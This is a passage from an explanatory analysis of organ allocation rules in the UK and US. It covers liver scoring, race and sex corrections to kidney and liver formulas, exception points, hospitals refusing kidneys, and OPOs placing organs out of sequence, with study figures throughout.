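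The modelling study by the score's critics also contains one of the best arguments for the score. After the scheme began, livers moved from younger to older patients, and the death rate on the waiting list became more even across age groups. The new scheme is fairer if fairness means an equal chance of surviving the wait, but not if it means equal waits or the most years of life.

Officials have not always been clear about which of these they want. Olive McGowan, chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, defended the scheme to the BBC as a way to stop people dying on the list and to transplant those "most in need". If that is the aim, the score does roughly what it should, and young people's longer waits follow from the chosen rule. If the aim is life-years, as promised in the scheme's publicity, the five-year limit is a fault in the prediction target. Krishna Menon, president of the British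 Transplantation Society, said that any change to favor one group would disadvantage another, which was also true of the change in 2018.

### Changes to the UK scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant refitted both models in October 2022, and Narayanan and colleagues describe the new version as a correction of the bias against cancer patients. In April 2025 the patient organizations were still asking whether the correction had worked. In May 2023, after discussion in two committees, officials also set the factor for whether a patient was in the hospital to zero in the non-cancer models. This factor was a statistically significant predictor, but admission depends partly on doctors' decisions, and a score that counts it can reward centers that admit patients more readily.

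A separate problem arose in September 2019, when a software update to the kidney and pancreas schemes also introduced an untested change to liver matching. The change altered how many named patients appeared on match runs and took eight days to remove.

A full review of the scheme followed in 2025. PSC Support responded to a late draft that September. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft recommended a score based on need that would add measures of quality of life to the risk of death and would not include age as an "unadjusted variable". It also proposed an appeals process, standard exception points for certain diagnoses and a public calculator. The charity complained that some changes agreed earlier had not been implemented for more than five years. It wanted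 local doctors to keep their discretion over livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which had been "a lifeline" for some of its members, until a new score had been shown to work.

If the present score already mostly measures need, the treatment of age may matter more than the change of name from benefit to need. Taking age out would move young patients up the list. If older patients do die sooner at the same blood results, some of them would also die as a result of the change, so the quality of M1's data matters a great deal. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-authored the 2023 critique of the cancer forecasts.

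UK heart allocation had a simpler age problem, because the fault was in the chosen rule and officials could fix it by changing the order of priority. Hearts from donors aged 16 or over went to adults ahead of children, and children waited five times longer, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). On December 2, 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for those hearts from the following week.

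### Waiting time returned to Black kidney patients

In the United States, the best-known correction concerns the estimate of how much fluid a patient's kidneys filter each minute, which doctors calculate from creatinine in the blood before the patient appears on a match run. An adult not on dialysis begins to earn waiting time only when this estimate falls to 20 milliliters or below. For decades, the standard equations raised the result for Black patients by about 16% to 18%. Studies in the 1990s had found higher creatinine in Black participants, which the researchers attributed to greater muscle mass, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*.

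When a white patient's estimated kidney function reaches 20 and waiting time starts, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood results has an estimate of 23.2. If their kidney function declines by the equivalent of 3 milliliters a year, the Black patient starts accruing waiting time about 11 months later. Each year of waiting earns one point, so the Black patient has 0.9 fewer points on every kidney match run. The gap remains if they later start dialysis, because waiting time that has already begun keeps its original start date.

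The OPTN adopted a race-free equation in 2022. In January 2023 it required hospitals to review and adjust the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equations had disadvantaged. A study by Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that this led to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings for Black candidates, HCPLive reported in 2026. The rate then levelled off.

One would expect a one-time correction to lead to a plateau, because people credited with extra years move up the list, many of them get kidneys, and patients who join later already have the right start date. Extra waiting time doesn't help people whom no hospital has listed. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, described the policy as settling a historical debt and said that getting onto the list remains the harder problem.

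Garimella also stressed that transplants for patients of other races did not fall. That can happen when the total number of transplants is rising, but each kidney that went to a patient with restored waiting time would otherwise have gone to someone else. The better defense of restoring the time is that the people who would have received those kidneys were ahead only because of a mistake. The rule that rewards waiting didn't need to change, because the error was in the data it used.

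### Donor race and hepatitis C

Race also affected how donor kidneys were scored. Until October 31, 2024, the KDPI rated a kidney as worse if the donor was Black or had hepatitis C. The OPTN removed both factors, partly in the hope that surgeons would turn down fewer usable kidneys. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted in the years before and after the change.

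| Donors | Year before | Year after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 66.9% | 71.5% | +4.6 |
| Not Black | 70.1% | 72.1% | +2.0 |
| With hepatitis C | 70.3% | 72.5% | +2.2 |
| Without hepatitis C | 69.6% | 72.0% | +2.4 |

Use of kidneys rose for every group, including those that had never carried either penalty, so the new formula was not the only cause. He and colleagues point to other regulatory changes in the same period. A fairer test is to compare the affected kidneys with the rest. Use of kidneys from Black donors rose by 2.6 percentage points more than use of other kidneys, shrinking the gap between them from 3.2 points to 0.6. There was no such extra rise for kidneys with hepatitis C. Surgeons were already using these slightly more often than others before the change, presumably because drugs can now cure the infection, so the old penalty seems to have prevented the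 use of few of them.

Within most KDPI categories, use of kidneys from Black donors and donors with hepatitis C fell, but relabelling can produce this result without any change in how surgeons behave. Suppose surgeons use 95% of the kidneys in a good category and 75% in a worse one, and the OPTN moves a batch of which they use 85% from the worse category to the good one. The move takes above-average kidneys out of the worse category and adds below-average kidneys to the good one, so both averages fall. Relabelling alone can't raise overall use, which increases only if surgeons accept kidneys that would previously have gone unused, perhaps because kidneys with a better KDPI are offered to different patients.

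In an earlier analysis, *Early evaluation of temporal trends in discard of deceased donor kidneys*, Oki, Ray and colleagues (2026) found no significant change in nonuse after the new formula arrived, either overall or for kidneys from Black donors or donors with hepatitis C. They studied 32,547 kidneys recovered between April 2024 and April 2025, of which 29.7% went unused. They reported that hepatitis C was a risk factor for nonuse before the change (*p* = 0.043) but not afterwards (*p* = 0.626). However, one result just inside the usual significance threshold and another outside it don't show that the two periods differed. Six months may have been too short for surgeons to adjust, or the later improvement may be due more to the other regulatory changes. The one-year figures for Black donors' kidneys are encouraging, but they don't prove that the formula was responsible.

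The change moved kidneys between patients. The number of Black donors' kidneys in the best category, a KDPI of 20% or less, rose by 144%, and the number from donors with hepatitis C rose nearly elevenfold. Because allocation in this category considers patients' expected survival, the same kidney that might have gone to an older patient with many points under its old score could now go to a younger patient with fewer. The OPTN still sorts kidneys by how long they are expected to last, but it corrected the data behind the sorting, where one term was out of date and the other used race as a stand-in for biology.

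### Extra MELD points for women

The liver correction of July 2023 added a term for sex to MELD, whereas the kidney correction removed one for race. Both corrections concern creatinine, which muscle produces. Women on average have less muscle than men, so a woman whose kidneys are failing as badly as a man's tends to have a lower creatinine reading, which led the earlier MELD score to understate her risk of dying. The race-free kidney equation keeps a term for sex because of the same difference in muscle. Both reforms reflect a judgment that the difference between the sexes is real and that the old adjustment for race rested on a stereotype.

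The 1.33 points that women now receive are worth about as much as a 13% higher creatinine reading in a patient with normal albumin. They raise the score of Elena, the liver patient in the previous section, from 26 to 27. Every woman registered as an adult gets the same addition, whether she is frail or muscular, and a frail man whose creatinine is just as misleading gets nothing. A test of kidney function that didn't depend on muscle would work better for all of them. As with race, the problem was in the data rather than in MELD's target, death within three months, which applies equally well to both sexes.

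The benefit of the points is harder to measure. HRSA's *Current policy & guidance* lists a three-month monitoring report from April 2024, but three months is a short time to detect a change in deaths. A longer before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of three changes, because the OPTN introduced the points, added albumin to the formula and lowered the creatinine ceiling on the same day. The points also don't help a small woman when a donor's liver is too big for her, because the computer removes her from the match run regardless of her score.

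## Departures the organ rules allow: exception points and refused offers

The corrections to MELD and the kidney formulas moved whole groups of patients up or down. US rules also let a hospital depart from the ranking in a single case. It can apply in writing for more priority than the formula gives its patient, or it can refuse an organ that the OPO offers, which takes little more than a code.

### Extra points for one liver patient

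Omar, an invented patient, has liver cancer, but his liver still works fairly well, so his blood tests give him a MELD score of only 12. The score doesn't account for the risk that, while he waits, his tumor will grow until a transplant can no longer help. US policy has given such patients exception points since 2002, according to *Racial Disparities in Candidates for Hepatocellular Carcinoma Liver Transplant*. In 2015 the OPTN added a six-month delay before the points begin, after some studies suggested that cancer patients had been getting too much priority.

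Omar's hospital applies for an exception on his behalf. On the OPTN form, it can request the standard score for his diagnosis, a score up to 20 points above or below a local median, or a MELD of 40, and it gives a written justification. Nine diagnoses, including the most common liver cancer, have standard criteria, and the computer approves any request that meets them (McDermott, 2025, *Updates to National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance*). Other requests go to the National Liver Review Board, which has separate panels for children, adults with tumors and adults with other diagnoses.

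Under OPTN's *National Liver Review Board Operational Guidelines* (2020), each request goes to five randomly chosen reviewers from transplant hospitals, and four must vote yes. The same threshold still applied to appeals in June 2025, according to OPTN (2025). Reviewers follow policy and written guidance. Where neither covers the case, they compare the patient's urgency with that of other patients who have the same score. If they deny the request, the hospital, but not Omar, can appeal to the same five reviewers, then to a separate appeals team and finally to OPTN's liver committee. If too few members of the appeals team join two calls in a row, the request succeeds automatically.

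The approved score then replaces Omar's 12 on the match run and varies with the donor's hospital. It usually equals the median MELD score of recent transplant recipients near that hospital, minus three. If the median is 31, Omar scores 28 and ranks above Elena, whose MELD is 27. If the median is 28 for the next donor, he scores 25 and ranks below her. According to HRSA's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026), nobody knows the exact score until the match is run.

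Setting exception scores at three points below the median MELD score also limits score inflation, because a patient who receives a liver at that score can't push the median up. Exception scores used to rise on a set schedule, and *Fair is fair* (2017) linked exception points to a steady climb in the median.

### Approvals and outcomes for liver patients

The national board replaced 11 regional boards in May 2019. Foutz (2022), in *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report*, compared the two years before then with the two years from February 2020. The approval rate for first requests fell from 88% to 81%, even though the computer automatically approved a larger share. Excluding automatic approvals, the rate fell from about 85% to 73%. Counting both first requests and renewals, the new board approved 88% of requests for adults with liver cancer, 72% for children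 and 64% for adults with other diagnoses.

Children depend on exceptions far more than adults do. Of the children under 12 who received livers in the later period, 41% had an exception for something other than cancer, compared with 4% of adults. The score probably fits young children badly, since it needs correcting so often. Foutz, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *The Pediatric National Liver Review Board*, found that hospitals had asked for too many points or sent too little information in nearly all the denied cases, so a denial doesn't always mean that reviewers thought a child was well enough to wait. When hospitals filed a new request after a denial instead of appealing, the board approved 56% of the new requests.

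The national board was meant to treat similar patients alike wherever they lived. Under the regional boards, the share of livers going to patients with non-cancer exceptions ranged from 11% to 23% across regions. Under the national board, it ranged from 4% to 8%. The gap shrank, but the highest region still had twice the share of the lowest.

The outcomes suggest that the old system gave exception patients too much priority. The table shows events per 100 years of waiting.

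| | Died or became too ill, before | After | Received a liver, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer exception | 17.9 | 17.3 | 69.7 | 57.3 |
| Other exception | 13.9 | 18.1 | 91.2 | 105.0 |
| No exception | 17.5 | 18.4 | 49.3 | 70.6 |

Before 2019, both exception groups received livers much faster than other patients, though they were no more likely to die or become too ill for a transplant. Since then, cancer patients have received livers more slowly than patients without exceptions, and the risks in all three groups have been close. The board can't be credited with all of this change, because the OPTN changed how distance affects liver allocation in February 2020 and the pandemic began a month later. The comparison also makes exception patients' outcomes look somewhat better than they were, because Foutz counted all of a patient's waiting time in each period as exception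 time if the patient ever had an approval, and patients must survive long enough to get one.

Under the new board, patients whose first request failed died or became too ill for a transplant at a rate of 20.1 per 100 patient-years, compared with 10.0 before. The counts, 18 events in 180 patient-years before and 64 in 318 after, give a *p*-value of about 0.01. Foutz called the change not statistically significant because the confidence intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. Stricter reviewing may explain part of the rise, since the new board probably turns down some fairly sick patients whom a regional board would have approved.

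Reviewers seem to consider how well a transplant would work, as well as how urgent it is. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) reports that they approved 84% and denied 15% of the 4,179 liver cancer requests that needed human review between July 2022 and July 2024. Denied patients had nearly three times the level of a blood marker for liver tumors. An aggressive tumor makes a transplant more urgent, so this difference would count against the board if only urgency mattered, but it also makes the cancer more likely to return afterwards. Scott Biggins, who chairs the OPTN's liver committee and co-wrote the analysis, took the pattern as evidence that reviewers were treating complex cases appropriately. That is plausible, though the analysis didn't cover how the denied patients would have done with a new liver.

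The UK has an appeals panel for liver patients who don't meet the standard criteria for joining the waiting list. Its approval doesn't bring extra priority, so an appeal could not have exempted someone like Sarah Meredith, who was already waiting, from the Transplant Benefit Score. The panel approved 128 of 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020, according to *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (2026), and five-year survival among the adults who then received livers was 90%. The panel evidently admitted people who could benefit, but it isn't known whether any of the 19 it declined could have done as well.

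### Hearts: the upgrade comes before the review

Since October 2018, US heart allocation has sorted adults into six statuses, with Status 1 the most urgent. Most patients qualify for the top statuses through measurements of heart function or the devices supporting their circulation. A hospital can also request a higher status if a doctor believes the patient has "an urgency and potential for benefit comparable" to that of other patients at that status.

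The OPTN expected that replacing three statuses with six would reduce the need for exceptions. Instead, exceptions rose from 3.4% to 17.8% of the waiting list and from 10% to 32% of transplant recipients, according to earlier research cited in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues, 2023). *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) found that 38% of the adults who joined the list between October 2018 and May 2025 had at least one exception request. Some hospitals made none, and others made one for every patient. Regional boards approved 96.9% of the requests.

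A heart patient gets the higher status as soon as the hospital requests an exception, and the board reviews the request afterwards. Requests take a median of three days to reach the board. By then, 3,007 of the 11,508 patients with requests had received a heart, including 174 whose requests the board later denied. Ahn and colleagues had match records for 163 of those 174 hearts and estimated that organ procurement organizations could have offered them to 11,374 other people, though at most 163 of them could have received one. Within six weeks, 1.4% of the 11,374 had died or become too ill for a transplant.

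Ahn and colleagues want boards to review exception requests before patients get the upgrade. By their figures, this would have prevented 174 transplants at a status the board rejected, but delayed the upgrade for 2,833 patients whose requests the board approved. Half of Status 1 exception patients get a heart within five days, so a three-day delay is serious. Boards would avoid most of this trade-off if they answered within hours.

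Coemans and colleagues also examined whether exception patients were as ill as others at the same status. They compared rates of death or removal from the list for being too ill, expressing each rate as a multiple of the Status 6 rate.

| Status | Met the standard criteria | Had an exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Exception patients at Statuses 1 and 2 were at lower risk than other patients at the same status, but at much higher risk than patients one status below. Coemans and colleagues therefore concluded that exceptions put patients at roughly the right status. At Statuses 3 and 4, exception patients were at higher risk than other patients at the same status.

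Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026) were more critical in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*. They scored individual patients on a 50-point scale that predicts death on the waiting list. At Status 1, 33% of exception patients scored below 40, compared with 2% of those who met the standard criteria. At Status 2, the figures were 41% and 19%. The two studies, which share a last author, Sommer Gentry, are compatible because a group's average risk can suit its status even if a third of its members are much less ill.

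The risk score is only a fair guide, however. Among exception patients at the top two statuses, it gave a patient who died waiting a higher score than one who didn't about 68% of the time. Some patients with low scores may also have had a good reason to apply. A large man with type O blood can accept few donor hearts, and some patients can't safely use the pump that would qualify them for a higher status. The lung score gives separate points for blood type and height, but hospitals have to argue that such heart patients are more urgent. Fatma and colleagues recommend separate priority for these disadvantages, which would leave fewer cases for the boards.

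### Kidneys refused on a patient's behalf

A surgeon can refuse a kidney without a board's permission. According to *Radical Transparency to Improve Equity in the Kidney Allocation System* (2023), more than 80% of donated kidneys go to someone other than the patient with the highest priority, and hospitals can decline offers without telling patients. These refusals are separate from out-of-sequence placement by organ procurement organizations.

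It is usually hard to tell whether a hospital refused a kidney because of the organ or because of the patient. King, Husain and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates*, avoided this problem by studying 11 hospitals that had no local competitors between 2015 and 2019, so the patients at the top of the match run for a local kidney were all one hospital's. If the hospital refused the kidney for its first patient and accepted it for its fourth, it can't have thought the kidney unusable.

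Of 4,668 kidneys transplanted locally, 68% went to someone ranked below the hospital's top patient. The share ranged from 54% to 77% between hospitals. When a hospital skipped its top patient, the kidney typically went to the fourth in line, though at one hospital it typically went to the ninth. Across all 231 centers that transplanted local kidneys in 2019, not just isolated hospitals, the share was 76%. Individual centers ranged from 0% to 100%, and those at the extremes were mostly small.

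The hospitals gave the donor's age or the kidney's quality as the reason for 65% of refusals. Suppose a kidney comes from a 60-year-old donor, and at one hospital Daniel, 32, ranks first and Ruth, 66, ranks fourth. A surgeon might reasonably give this kidney to Ruth and wait for one that will last longer for Daniel. King and colleagues found signs of such matching. When hospitals cited quality, the skipped patient's expected-survival score was typically 10 percentile points better than the recipient's. But the gap varied widely, and in many cases the skipped patient had the worse outlook. Even among the best kidneys, with a KDPI of 20% or less, only 44% went to the top-ranked patient.

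Hospitals also have a reason to be cautious that has little to do with Daniel. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* (2019) argues that US regulation may discourage hospitals from using less-than-ideal kidneys because it concentrates on how patients fare soon after a transplant. A kidney that fails early counts against the hospital more visibly than a patient's extra year on dialysis does.

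King and colleagues also compared 3,015 patients who eventually received a kidney. Those whom the hospital had skipped at least once waited a median of 10.4 months after joining the list, compared with 3.7 months for the rest. The best kidney offered to a skipped patient typically had a KDPI of 28%, compared with 47% for the one they received. Skipped patients were somewhat less likely to be white, Hispanic or female, and more likely to be obese.

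These figures don't prove that refusals caused the longer waits. Patients who wait longer get more offers, so they have more chances to be skipped. KDPI also leaves out factors, such as kidney size, that might make a kidney unsuitable for a particular patient. But the comparison includes only people who got a kidney, so it misses patients who died waiting for another offer after a refusal.

Allyson Hart, who helped design public tools for comparing US transplant centers, told the Associated Press that patients can sometimes get a cautious hospital to accept more organ offers just by asking why other centers are faster.

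Refusals can also leave an organ unused. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2016 to 2020, surgeons transplanted 78% of the livers offered from donors who had died by brain death, but only 31% of those from donors whose hearts had stopped. Blood type mattered as well as quality. The odds of a liver going unused were about four times as high if the donor had blood type AB rather than O, presumably because few patients can accept an AB liver. A refusal in a model's training data therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the organ was bad.

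### Judging a choice without seeing the alternative

If Daniel's surgeon refuses a kidney, the records will show how Daniel does on dialysis or with a later kidney, but not how he would have done with the one refused. The kidney's success in Ruth doesn't show that it would have lasted long enough for Daniel, because she may need it for only a few years. For heart exceptions, the records don't show how long patients who received transplants would have survived without them. The UK's waiting-list data for livers have the same gap. If the sickest exception patients get hearts first, the data on survival without a transplant will come mostly from healthier patients, and exceptions will look less urgent than they were.

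In the heart data, exceptions at Statuses 3 and 4 seem to correct a rule that underrates some very sick patients. At Statuses 1 and 2, they probably give a sizable minority more priority than their illness warrants, as both the observed deaths and the risk scores suggest. Kidney refusals are common and often follow a sensible pattern, but we can't tell from King and colleagues' figures whether they helped or harmed the skipped patients.

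The liver board's procedure would allow a better test because the OPTN assigns reviewers at random, so one of two patients with nearly identical cases can get a lenient panel and the other a strict one. Comparing such patients' outcomes would show how much exception points help borderline patients. Measuring how much the points harm everyone else would require a second comparison, of the patients ranked just below these borderline patients on each match run.

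## Organs placed outside the official order

Unlike exceptions and refusals, out-of-sequence placement breaks the allocation rules. OPOs rarely used it before 2020, but by 2024 they placed more than a fifth of transplanted kidneys this way, usually with the stated aim of avoiding waste.

### How an OPO leaves the list

Suppose Daniel is 40th on the match run for a kidney of middling quality and Ruth is 460th. The hospitals of the first 28 patients refuse it, and the kidney has been on ice for some hours. A coordinator at the OPO phones Ruth's hospital, which often accepts kidneys that others turn down, and makes an "open offer", which lets the hospital give the kidney to any of its suitable patients. The hospital gives it to Ruth. Nobody offered it to Daniel's hospital, which might have wanted it for him.

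OPOs decide whom to phone in different ways. The Alliance's *Advancements in Action* describes an OPO that ranks hospitals twice a year by how readily they accept hard-to-place kidneys, with an adjustment for geography. Members of the OPTN's kidney committee acknowledged that other OPOs keep informal "hot lists" of willing hospitals (OPTN, 2025). One member said that his program got 70% to 80% of its kidney transplants from open offers.

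The OPO has 30 days to complete the match run record, including a bypass code for the patients it skipped. Yu, Husain and colleagues counted these codes on the match runs of kidneys transplanted from 2020 to 2024 (*Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, 2026).

| Code | Reason recorded | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| 863 | Offer not made due to expedited placement attempt | 13,759,329 |
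| 799 | Other, specify (only where the text pointed to out-of-sequence placement) | 1,057,286 |
| 861 | Operational, OPO | 271,566 |
| 862 | Donor medical urgency | 3,675 |

(The totals are so large because each kidney can have thousands of patients on its match run. The official definition also includes a fifth code, 887, for patients who got no offer because of expedited placement.)

A reviewer who sees code 863 knows that the OPO was in a hurry, but not why. Code 799 is harder to interpret, because OPOs also use it when no patient has been skipped. For example, according to the OPTN plan for dealing with out-of-sequence placement, an OPO may generate a new match run and enter 799 for patients whose hospitals refused the same organ on the first one. Yu and colleagues therefore searched the accompanying text for words such as "aggressive" and "open offer". Even a hospital studying its own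 transplants may not know why it received a kidney out of sequence. In *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026) had no standardized data on the reasons for such placements at the University of Wisconsin.

### Growth, and why the percentages differ

A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* counted 342 kidneys transplanted out of sequence in 2020 and 2,927 in 2023, according to *Health Equity*, a blog by the law firm Hooper Lundy. Mohan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities*, reported nearly the same counts, 340 and 2,931, or 2.3% and 15.8% of transplants. Yu and colleagues found 3,489 in 2023 and 4,595 in 2024. Their 2023 count is probably higher mostly because it includes free-text entries under code 799. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney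 out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* also attributes lower counts to the omission of such entries.

The rate also depends on the denominator. The 4,595 kidneys in 2024 were 22.6% of that year's kidney transplants from deceased donors. In their study of the KDPI change, He et al. found 4,589 out-of-sequence kidneys in the year to October 2024 but put the rate at 20.2%. They divided by 22,762 kidneys, although they also report 20,854 transplants in the same paper, which would give 22.0%.

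Figures for all organs together are lower, because OPOs skip patients less often for hearts and lungs. Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, gives about 1% for 2019 and 18% for 2024. Many official figures are medians across OPOs, so a small OPO counts as much as a large one. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* reports that rates at individual OPOs ranged from 0% to 43% in 2022 and 2023, and that five OPOs were responsible for 29% of all cases.

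All of these counts may be too low. In some open offers, the hospital enters ordinary refusals for its patients ranked above the one it chose, so the placement appears to have followed the list.

### Two kidneys from one donor

A kidney that an OPO places out of sequence may be worse than its KDPI indicates, which makes it hard to compare with other kidneys. Yu and colleagues therefore studied 4,313 donors for whom the OPO placed one kidney in the official order and then left the list to place the other. Each donor's kidneys had the same donor age, medical history and KDPI, and a hospital had already accepted one of them in the normal way.

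| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such donors | 97 | 323 | 881 | 1,315 | 1,698 |
| OPOs involved | 15 | 46 | 56 | 55 | 56 |
| Median KDPI | 54% | 51% | 48% | 48% | 55% |
| Median position at which the OPO left the list | 393 | 66 | 46 | 27 | 28 |
| Median number of hospitals offered the kidney by then | 14 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 10 |

The study's best-known result, the fall from position 393 to 28, somewhat exaggerates the change. The 2020 figure comes from only 97 kidneys at 15 OPOs, and most of the fall came in a single year. The number of hospitals that had received offers fell much less, from 14 to 10. Because a large hospital can refuse for hundreds of patients at once, position 393 may be only a few hospitals further down the list than position 28.

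Still, OPOs were leaving the list sooner, and the kidneys' KDPI had hardly changed. Researchers often call a kidney hard to place after 100 refusals. When OPOs left the list before that point, a larger share of the refusals concerned the patient, such as a failed compatibility test, rather than the donor or organ. Patient-related refusals gave the OPO less reason to expect the next hospital to refuse too.

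The two groups of recipients differed considerably.

| | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median position on the match run | 9 | 462 |
| Median age | 57 | 60 |
| Female | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Transplant before starting dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
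| Median years on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Median hours the kidney spent on ice | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Median distance traveled (nautical miles) | 122 | 164 |

Some of these gaps would exist no matter how the kidney got so far down the list. Waiting time earns points, so patients near position 9 have usually spent longer on dialysis than patients near position 462. If the hospitals of the first 461 patients had refused the kidney in the proper order, it would still have gone to someone with a shorter wait, who might also be more likely to have private insurance. The placement was unfair only when somebody between positions 28 and 462 would have taken the kidney, and we can't tell from the data how often that happened.

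Yu and colleagues also doubt that OPOs were acting efficiently. One might expect an OPO in a hurry to offer the second kidney to the hospital that had just accepted the first, but only 14% of the second kidneys went there. Those that went elsewhere traveled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for those that went to the same hospital. However, both groups spent about the same time on ice, and there are innocent explanations for sending the second kidney elsewhere. For example, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, a hospital that has accepted one risky kidney may not want another from the same donor.

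The second kidney may also have been the less attractive one. The registry doesn't record whether one kidney of a pair was damaged, but it records which side each came from, and 58% of the kidneys placed out of sequence were right kidneys. Surgeons often prefer the left kidney because its longer vein makes it easier to implant. This preference can explain only a small part of the practice, since 50% would be right kidneys even if side made no difference.

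After adjustment for recipients' characteristics, those who received the out-of-sequence kidney died at 0.84 times the rate of those who received its twin (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.02), and their kidneys failed at 0.87 times the rate (0.70 to 1.08). Neither difference is statistically significant. Yu and colleagues conclude that letting hospitals choose recipients freely didn't improve results. But an OPO trying to save a kidney needs the kidney only to work, and these worked about as well as their twins despite nearly five more hours on ice. The comparison also includes only transplanted kidneys, so it can't show how many the practice saved.

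### Livers and lungs

Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, found that the share of livers OPOs placed out of sequence also rose, from 5% in 2019 to 18% in 2024, and that OPOs left the list progressively earlier. Rates ranged from 2% to 39% across OPOs and from 0% to 55% across hospitals. The study found no correlation between more frequent skipping and more organs transplanted from an OPO's donors, though one might be expected if skipping patients saved livers.

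The hospitals that accepted more out-of-sequence livers also accepted more offers overall. OPOs may have correctly identified the willing hospitals, or these hospitals' acceptance rates may have been high partly because OPOs phoned them first. ConsultantLive reported conference findings by Lin, Lee and Saghafian that 15 of 57 OPOs accounted for half of all cases, and that certain hospitals consistently received livers from far away.

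The lung evidence fits the stated reason for the practice better. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, studied 7,914 transplants between September 2021 and June 2024, of which 558 (7.1%) were out of sequence. The rate rose from 4% to 10% after the OPTN introduced the current type of lung score. The lungs placed out of sequence came more often from donors whose hearts had stopped, took up oxygen less well and traveled further, so OPOs did have more reason to worry about placing them.

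Recipients of these lungs were less ill than other recipients, and fewer of them needed intensive care or a ventilator before the operation. They also left the hospital sooner and had less early rejection, even after statistical adjustment. A surgeon may have good reason to put a difficult lung into a stronger patient. But the score gives urgency as much weight as survival, and placing lungs out of sequence shifted that balance without a board vote.

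### Whether it saves kidneys

Defenders of the practice point first to changes made around 2021. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* reports that researchers attribute the rise to two of them. The OPTN began to allocate kidneys within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, which brought more hospitals into each match run. At about the same time, the government revised the performance measures that hold OPOs accountable for getting organs transplanted. As a result, OPOs had more hospitals to contact and a stronger incentive to avoid leaving a kidney unused.

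Allocation did become slower. The average time between the first and last electronic offer of a kidney was about 15 hours before the change to circles and 19.7 hours by June 2025, according to the OPTN kidney committee's figures. The leaders of OPTN's operations and safety committee described out-of-sequence placement as an attempt to reduce nonuse of organs in a system unable to handle increasingly complex donors. *Fixing a Mismatch*, which favors giving older kidneys to older patients nearby, argues that the practice "makes moral sense" if OPOs use it properly, because the official order can waste hours on offers to distant hospitals that end up refusing.

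The kidney committee's figures also show that nonuse rose from under 20% in 2019 to around 28% in 2025. The OPTN points out that nonuse and skipping increased together. But an increase in hard-to-place kidneys would raise both, and nonuse might have been even higher without the skipping. Research by Adler and colleagues, cited in the OPTN plan, found that the OPOs that skipped most often recovered lower-quality kidneys.

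A better test is whether the kidneys placed out of sequence were at risk of going unused. Mohan and colleagues found that 41% of them had a KDPI under 50%, and saw no appreciable effect on overall kidney use. Among the best kidneys, those with a KDPI of 20% or less, He and colleagues' figures show that OPOs placed 8% out of sequence in the year to October 2024, when only 3% of all kidneys in that range went unused. It seems unlikely that most of that 8% would otherwise have gone unused.

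Perhaps a third to a half of the out-of-sequence placements had a plausible justification. In *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns*, a third of the kidneys placed out of sequence had already been refused at least 100 times. The kidney committee applied its draft definition of a hard-to-place kidney to transplants in 2024, and 48% of those placed out of sequence met it, compared with 33% of all transplanted kidneys. These figures imply that a little under 30% of the kidneys placed in the normal order also met the definition, so hard-to-place kidneys could sometimes be placed without leaving the list.

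Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon who worked on the paired-kidney study, says there is little debate that some rescue pathway is needed, but that inconsistent practices can undermine trust even when everyone acts in good faith (Yu, 2026, *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*).

### The federal crackdown

On February 21, 2025, the health secretary directed the OPTN to curb out-of-sequence placement. The directive required an audit of how OPOs used "Other, specify", more precise refusal codes, a formal definition of an organ offer and a ban on "batched" offers. It also required a compliance plan and a public tool showing how often OPOs skipped patients. In its response, the OPTN's data committee pointed out that revising the refusal codes alone would miss the main problem, because OPOs record their reasons for skipping patients in the bypass codes. The OPTN estimated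 that revising both sets of codes would take 14 to 19 months.

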